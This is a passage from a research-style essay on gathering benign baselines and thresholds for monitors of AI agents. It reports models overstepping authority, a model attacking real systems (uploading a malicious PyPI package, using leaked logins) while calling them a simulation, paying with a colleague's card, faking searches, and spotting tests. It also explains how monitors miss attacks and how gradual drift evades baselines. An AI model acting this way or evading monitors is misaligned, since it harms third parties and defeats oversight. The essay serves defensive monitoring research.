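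Much else doesn't carry over, because it depends on the agent's settings and surroundings. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting increased its average number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4, with the model and surrounding software unchanged. Claude Code made 92.4% of its edits with its built-in editing tool, and Codex only 30.9%. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a change in the environment also raised the average number of tool-use rounds per task from 10.7 to 12.7, though the number had mostly settled again by the fourth task. To identify the model inside a coding agent, the method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) keeps the task fixed, because unrelated differences in content would obscure the model's own habits.

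Rittinghouse's objection is therefore strong for an agent that does one job with a few tools, but weak for a coding agent that has a shell and a user who keeps changing the request. In both cases, the test has to use the same settings as the deployment.

Because every copy of an agent runs the same model, developers can find a habit the copies share in a few test runs, whereas observing a few office workers reveals little about others. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found this kind of consistency when it ran each task four times. On tasks where a model overstepped its authority at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. But the copies get different tasks, and a few runs won't show what an agent does with a request nobody tested. If the monitor wrongly flags a shared habit, it will also do so in every copy that meets the same situation.

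### What a judge takes from its sample

The second premise can also apply to a language-model judge, even though the judge has no learned baseline that could be wrong. Developers revise its prompt by trying it on a sample, and if it gives a score, they choose its alarm level the same way. That sample can be as unrepresentative as a training set.

Scripted tasks influence a language-model judge less than they influence a learned allowlist. Suppose developers test a judge on 200 scripted tasks and find that it blocks harmless software installations, so they add a sentence to its prompt that allows installations from the official public store. If none of the tasks involved a company with a private store, the judge may block installations from private stores in deployment. An allowlist learned from the same tasks would flag every package name that didn't appear in them. The judge depends less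 on the tasks because its model already learned what a private software store is during general training.

The premise therefore holds in a weaker form for judges. A judge may do well on deployed agents, as Anthropic's did on its employees' tool calls, but developers need real sessions to find out whether it does.

### What a test run has to imitate

Developers who script an office worker's activity have to invent everything the worker does, but a test run of an agent contains the real agent, so they imitate only the user, the task and the surroundings. The recorded baseline therefore includes the agent's odd habits even if the developers don't know about them. For example, a baseline recorded from Claude Code will include the temporary files it writes in every session.

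This is the best reason to expect agent monitors to do better than host detectors did. However, the variety that scripts leave out comes mainly from the user, task and surroundings, and a developer still has to work to capture it, even though the agent's style is captured without extra effort.

Some developers can avoid inventing the users too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count the misbehaviour in these replies and check the forecast against real traffic after release.

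OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the test system and the live one, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, which raised the average error only from 1.75 to 2.44. For these forecasts, then, differences between the test and live systems caused larger errors than using older conversations did.

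An agent's surroundings are harder to copy because its next step may depend on a file, a server or a failed command. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex. A judge built on GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator worked unaided. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers had improved the simulator over several rounds against this kind of judge,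 so a different judge might still find a difference.

This method makes the third premise false for a company that already has a similar agent in use. Even then, the new model writes only one reply, no user reacts to it, and people may give a more capable model different work. The premise remains true for the first agent of its kind, and usually for outsiders, because, as OpenAI points out, laboratories usually can't share users' private conversations with independent researchers.

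### Models that take their situation for a test

Unlike a scripted office worker, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests can remain informative only if their designers consider that systems may understand their circumstances and reason strategically about them. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

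To measure how easily a model can tell real use from a test, Williams and colleagues gave complete GPT-5.2 sessions to a fresh copy of the same model and asked which kind each was. They also used a monitor to check whether GPT-5.2 had reasoned during the sessions about how it was being overseen or scored.

| Source of sessions | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
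| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a regenerated reply | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| SWE-Bench, a public set of coding tasks | 100% | 29% |
| MonorepoBench, OpenAI's private coding tasks | 99.5% | 17% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |

The first column shows that a model can tell tests from real use when asked. It does not show that the model being tested behaved differently, or even that it was thinking about tests. The judge relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". This is a problem for an anomaly monitor even if the agent never notices the difference. If one reader can separate test sessions from real ones almost perfectly, a monitor trained only on tests may flag the real ones as anomalous. Part of the gap, though, comes from comparing coding tasks with ChatGPT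 conversations, which did not include Codex sessions. Coding tests would be harder to tell from real coding work.

The second column comes closer to showing a change in behaviour, since a model that reasons about how its work will be scored may choose its actions accordingly. The effect on a monitor would depend on the direction of the change. If an agent is more careful in tests, the baseline will lack its bolder but harmless actions, which later cause false alarms. If it is less careful because nothing seems real, the baseline may include reckless actions, which the monitor then learns to accept.

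### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each prompt described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning.

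Anthropic doubts that this was an honest mistake. When its researchers showed the tools' outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the session with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then admitted the possibility more often, but its actions did not change significantly. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

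It is therefore unclear how much the stated belief caused the behaviour. In later simulated exercises, two newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said the environment was fake. This is consistent with the belief causing the actions, although in those exercises the environment really was fake.

The incidents show that the same action can be harmless in one place and an attack in another, with little in the log to distinguish them. Uploading a malicious package to an imitation of PyPI, for example, hurts nobody. If developers included such exercises in a benign baseline, a monitor could learn to treat an attack on the real PyPI as normal. The problem also arises outside security work. In one training task, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that it was only in a sandbox. Someone collecting sessions that did no damage might well keep that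 one. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts with this kind of excuse in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through its screen.

Anthropic also checked what two of its judges, Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor, would have done in the three incidents it studied in depth. The offline monitor reads sessions afterwards, including the model's reasoning.

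| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions flagged; about 50% without the reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated. That error did not involve a benign sample, so a better sample would not have prevented it. Auto mode's 7% is closer to a mismatch. Anthropic suggests that the session looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions say not to block. An exception suited to isolated exercises thus let most of a real attack through, much as an unsuitable baseline might.

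Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous security work had the opposite problem, flagging more than 40% of turns in each of the three sessions, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in security exercises, because they would flag too much activity that is normal there but would be alarming almost anywhere else.

These incidents still provide little evidence about how often monitors fail on deployed agents. They consist of seven runs, all of which began with an instruction to attack something, and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. They include no ordinary sessions, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. Neither of the two judges had learned a benign baseline, so the results can't show how a monitor that had learned one would have performed.

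### Updates that reach every agent at once

A new model can change the decisions of every agent that runs on it at once, whereas people in an office rarely all change their habits at the same time. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* suggests resetting a person's baseline when they change jobs, which is manageable because it usually concerns one account at a time. The closest parallel in host detection is a software update on every computer, but that doesn't change the users.

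The size of the change depends on what the monitor measures. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both made between 13 and 14 calls per task to the environment they were working in, but GPT-5.4 searched records of earlier work 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would barely change the count on a monitor that tracked calls to the environment, but would raise it 46-fold on one that tracked searches of past records.

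Suppose an update gives agents a harmless new behavior that is absent from the monitor's calibration data and appears in 5% of 10,000 daily sessions. Operators get 500 extra false alarms on the first day. Because these alarms share a single cause, they should be easier to group than alarms set off by unusual actions from 500 different people. But if the new behavior were harmful instead, a rule that dismisses large groups of alarms would dismiss every alarm about it.

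Updates can introduce harmful behaviour as well as remove it. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and a monitor calibrated on GPT-5 would have had no examples of this. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated security exercise designed to provoke bad behaviour, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%.

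Operators may not know that a model has been updated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The evidence for overnight changes is much weaker. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed a safety check one day and failed it the next, and suggests that the provider changed its systems without announcing it. A single failure could also be chance, because the same model often gives different answers to the same request.

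A baseline can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because behaviour changes between updates. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also altered its instructions to the models during those deployments, which may account for some of the variation.

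*Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that a monitor whose baseline comes from an old model may produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of security. It proposes suspending every affected agent until the operators have built a new baseline. But a suspended agent does no work for real users, so the new baseline would have to come from test runs, and the third premise would apply again after every update.

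## How a benign baseline for an agent can be gathered

A trustworthy baseline for an agent requires real sessions, which exist only once people use the agent. A cautious developer wants a working monitor before then. The first users do need some protection, but it does not have to come from a monitor with a learned baseline. While developers collect sessions, they can confine the agent to a sandbox, ask a person to approve risky actions, or rely on a language-model judge.

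### Starting with a few users

The most direct method is to give the agent to employees or a few customers and have the monitor score every session without anyone acting on the scores. This also keeps the monitor from changing the behavior being recorded. When a monitor blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way to do the task, and those extra steps become part of the baseline.

A silent trial captures the real user, task, tools and settings together, but it misses people unlike the first users. JetBrains engineers, for example, had much shorter conversations with their agents than SWE-chat's users did, so a baseline from one group might suit the other badly. The main drawback is that the learned monitor doesn't protect anyone during the trial, and the safeguards used in its place have weaknesses too. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few of the dangerous commands.

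Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* to collect two to four weeks of baseline data on each agent, including how often it picks each tool and how often it hands a task to a person. A companion page on spending, *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, gives the same period and suggests a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. AWS reports no error rates for either recommendation, so they show what a large provider considers sensible practice but not whether it works.

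The suggested alert levels could also mislead. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and 0.13% more than three. Agent activity is far more lopsided. As in the Copilot data, a few enormous sessions pull up both the mean and the standard deviation, so operators would have to count the alarms to learn the real alarm rate.

### Replaying recorded sessions

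A developer who has recordings of one agent can use them to try out another, but this requires a simulated user who wants what the real user wanted and reacts to the new agent. Resending the real user's messages doesn't work, because many of them respond to something the old agent did. For example, "Undo that commit" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds such replays from public recordings of coding agents. A simulated user receives a summary of each agent turn and either sends a message or stays silent, based on notes about the original user's goals and what prompted each of their messages. Four people compared simulated and real trajectories, and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, where guessing would give 50%.

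The recorded sessions that can be replayed are a small and unusual selection. Wu and colleagues could turn only 109 of 11,260 sessions (0.97%) into replayable tasks. They needed a public code repository they could restore to its earlier state and a result they could check. They rejected sessions whose main purpose depended on private credentials, live services or deploying software. An agent is more likely to do something that looks like an attack in those sessions, so a baseline made from the replays would omit much of the harmless activity that causes false alarms.

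Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tried to make the simulated user more adaptable. A language model first extracts what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what led the user to raise it. If the real user objected to a premature commit, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also commits too early. Kim and colleagues compared their simulator with the one from SWE-Together on 89 recorded sessions:

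| Measure | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the real user's next reply, out of 100 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Similarity over three replies in a row, out of 100 | 40.4 | 44.9 |
| Replays where the user let the agent continue although the real user had stepped in | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| Replays where the user asked for work the real user never requested | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| Replays where the user left out a request that still applied | 35.4% | 21.3% |

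A language model judged the similarity. Both simulators resembled the real user less when they had to build on their own earlier replies. Sixteen people who supplied their own sessions said that 49% of SWE-WhatIf's replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

For a monitor, the simulated users' passive replies matter more than their wording. A simulated user can pass for human and still rarely stop the agent, so the baseline will contain too few corrections and changes of direction. SWE-WhatIf's extra requests, such as asking the agent to run its checks again, would add tool calls that the real session never had. SWE-chat's users sometimes interrupted the agent in the middle of a turn, which neither simulator can do. Nobody has yet measured whether replays receive the same anomaly scores as real sessions, which a monitor's developer would need to know.

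OpenAI's version avoids most of the problem by having the new model write only one reply to a real conversation, but OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit doesn't affect setting a threshold that allows 0.1% false alarms, but it matters for finding out what the strangest harmless session looks like.

### Adding harmless activity that looks like an attack

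A developer with no recordings can at least script harmless events that resemble attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a technology company with 200 employees, 23 internal services and about 415,000 log events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack and harmless look-alikes, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage or a backup copying a huge amount of data at night. Each look-alike has a label, so a researcher can trace a false alarm to its cause.

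In one two-day simulation, a detector that combined weak signals about each person or machine raised 32.7 false alarms a day, and look-alikes caused 16.0 of them. A simulation without look-alikes would therefore have missed about half of the false alarms.

The backups also show how harmless activity that resembles an attack can cause detectors to miss real ones. Detectors that ignored the time of day raised alarms about the nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks that copied unusual amounts of data between sites. With separate baselines for each hour and data source, the system caught 29 of 39 bulk data thefts of various kinds without adding a false alarm. Canale wrote these baselines after noticing the missed attacks, so the result shows that such baselines can catch these attacks, but not how well a developer would do without knowing the attacks in advance.

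The method captures only the look-alikes that somebody thought of, at rates they chose. Canale's simulated employees were also too similar to one another. The Gini coefficient of their activity, which is 0 when everyone is equally active, was 0.05, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. Making the employees more varied didn't change which detectors did best.

Detecting attackers was much harder in real login records from Los Alamos than in the simulation. Signals of never-before-seen behaviour fired 32,000 times a day, and the detectors found the attackers only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. The use of simulated users explains only part of the difference, because the simulation also had 35 sources that could be linked, while the Los Alamos records came from one.

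Developers of agent monitors have begun to use harmless look-alikes too. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) includes 50 conversations per agent in which a user harmlessly volunteers sensitive information. A keyword filter flagged 56% of those with a medical agent. The alarms Sophos recorded would supply more examples, such as an agent trying a second download tool after a security rule blocks the first.

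### Placing scripted attacks in real activity

To test detectors of malicious employees, Carnegie Mellon University combined real benign activity with scripted attacks in the early 2010s. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the data, which covered about 5,500 people at an unnamed company and 5.5 million actions a day, including logins, emails, file access and web browsing.

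For *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (2014), Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote each attack as an episode of a fictional crime series. They chose real employees whose jobs and habits suited the characters, then blended the characters' actions into those employees' records. The researchers who built the detectors learned who the culprits were only after submitting their results.

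In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues (2014) used eight months of this data, with 27 attacks based on 13 scenarios. A combination of many detectors had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on the month. Senator and colleagues had reported AUCs of up to 0.979 for individual detectors. They also found up to 65 times as many malicious user-days among the 50 most suspicious as among a random 50. Only 0.08% of user-days were malicious, so even at 65 times the random rate, only two or three of the 50 would be malicious.

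Inserting invented attacks into recordings of real sessions makes it possible to measure both false alarms on real work and missed attacks on known targets. A purely scripted dataset or an unlabelled recording can't measure both. Apollo Research did something similar with recordings of coding agents. The method requires real sessions, so it can test a baseline but not replace one. The attacks are also only as realistic as their writers make them, and the join between real and invented activity may make them easier to detect.

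The join between recorded and inserted activity is harder to hide with an agent. If a researcher inserts a stolen password at step 20, the agent won't mention it in its recorded reasoning at step 21. One remedy is to restart the agent from step 20 in a copy of its environment and let it produce the remaining steps itself.

### Setting the threshold on live traffic

Operators can use real sessions to set a new threshold even for a monitor trained on scripts. They run the monitor silently, collect benign sessions and set the threshold at the highest score among them. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent sessions support a false positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The same number is enough to check an existing threshold if no session raises an alarm. If one does, the same bound requires about 4,700 sessions in total, and if two do, about 6,300.

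They need more if the sessions resemble one another, as sessions from the same project often do. The usual correction for grouped samples is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of sessions, m is the number per project and ρ measures how alike a project's sessions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 sessions per project and ρ = 0.1, the operators would need about 8,700 sessions to match 3,000 independent ones. A trial with 100 sessions a day would take almost three months. A company with 10,000 a day would have enough within a day, but should still wait at least a week, since weekend sessions differ from weekday ones.

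A new threshold corrects the false alarm rate but may reduce detection. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent on a set task loops too often. At one threshold, the monitor caught 85.2% of failed runs, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. At a stricter threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failed runs. If a new threshold similarly reduces the detection of attacks, the developers have to retrain the monitor or give it better information.

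A threshold can also go out of date. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and set its threshold to allow 0.1% false positives. In two of the next eleven months, the actual rates were 0.35% and 0.62%, the latter about six times the target, although AUC never fell below 0.9986. Canale therefore recommends watching the alarm rate rather than AUC.

### What can spoil a live baseline

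Live sessions may already include attacks. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one session in a thousand is an attack, and that after retraining, benign sessions score 0 on average and attacks score 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold set at the highest of 3,000 benign scores would typically be about 3.5 and would catch 69% of attacks. But 3,000 live sessions would include about three attacks. If nobody noticed them, the threshold would typically rise to about 4.8, and the monitor would catch only 21% of later attacks.

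Operators can greatly reduce how much attacks in the baseline distort the threshold by reading the 30 or so highest-scoring sessions before they set it, because the other sessions hardly affect it. Attacks with low scores would still enter the training data. Senator and colleagues treated everything they collected as legitimate because malicious employees are rare. That is reasonable for training on data from 5,500 people, but riskier for a threshold that depends on the few highest-scoring sessions.

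Updating the baseline regularly gives attackers another opening. AWS advises customers to update baselines weekly for agents they are still developing and monthly or less often for stable ones, because a monitor whose baseline never changes will eventually flag every day as abnormal. But suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an agent reads 30% more customer records than in the previous week. An attacker who increases the number of records read by 10% a week will more than double it in eight weeks without triggering an alarm. With a fixed baseline from before the attack, the monitor would raise an alarm in the third week.

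Young and colleagues describe this danger in human insiders, who can build up a record of seemingly normal activity by turning malicious gradually. Operators could keep an old baseline alongside the current one and investigate any large difference between them. This would bring back some false alarms about legitimate changes, but a person would only occasionally have to review them.

Privacy restricts what anyone can collect. Agent logs can contain private code, passwords and personal details. Kim and colleagues warn that a simulated user built from someone's sessions may expose these further. In their user study, they removed credentials and identifying details on the participants' own computers before uploading anything. Senator and colleagues could use their company's data only inside a closed facility.

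Such limits can bias the baseline as well as shrink it. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A monitor calibrated on the remaining ChatGPT conversations might not suit a company whose employees often attach files. Removing the text of tool calls protects users better but prevents the monitor from distinguishing a test run from the deletion of a database.

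Finally, a model update can make much of the collected baseline obsolete. Operators can reduce the disruption by moving only some users to the new model at first. If the new model handles 5% of 10,000 daily sessions, they will have 3,000 sessions from it in six days, while the existing baseline still applies to everyone on the old model. In the meantime, grouping similar false alarms, as Xiao and colleagues did for host detectors, could reduce the work of reviewing them. A small company with 100 sessions a day would need 30 days to collect 3,000 even if it moved everyone at once, and might receive another update soon afterwards.

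### A direct test

An experiment could measure the effect of a scripted baseline on agent monitors by changing only the baseline. It would use one monitor and one agent, with the same model, tools and settings throughout. The researchers would collect equal numbers of scripted and real sessions and prepare three versions of the monitor:

| Version | Training sessions | Sessions for setting the threshold |
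| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted | Scripted | Scripted |
| Reset | Scripted | Real |
| Real | Real | Real |

All three would then score the same held-out real sessions, from users and projects that appear in neither baseline, and the same attacks. The researchers could insert the attacks into copies of real sessions, as Carnegie Mellon did, and restart the agent after each insertion. They would report false alarms, attacks caught and AUC for each version.

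If the scripted version raised many more false alarms than the reset version, its threshold would be the cause. The two would have the same AUC, because each session gets the same score from both. If the real version had a higher AUC, training on scripts would also have made the ranking of sessions worse, which a new threshold alone could not fix. The real version could also catch fewer attacks, which would suggest that real users' harmless activity overlaps with attacks.

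The test would have to be fairly large. With 10,000 held-out sessions, false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.3% would produce about 10 and 30 false alarms, enough to tell the two rates apart if the sessions were reasonably independent. With 200 attacks, a detection rate of 82% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The researchers could run the same comparison on a language-model judge, using either scripted or real sessions to revise its prompt and choose its threshold.

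A search of research preprints found no study that made this comparison for agents, though it may have missed one. *Automata from Agent Traces* was among the closest results, but its monitor was trained on benchmark runs and tested on more of them.

Public data would allow a small version of this test now. The 109 SWE-Together tasks each have a recording with a real user, and researchers can replay them with a simulated one. That is far too few sessions to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, since even zero false positives would leave an upper limit of about 2.8%, but it would be enough to show whether a monitor gives real users' sessions noticeably higher scores than simulated ones. A company that already records thousands of its employees' sessions a day could run the full test, and would need to write only the scripted tasks and the attacks.
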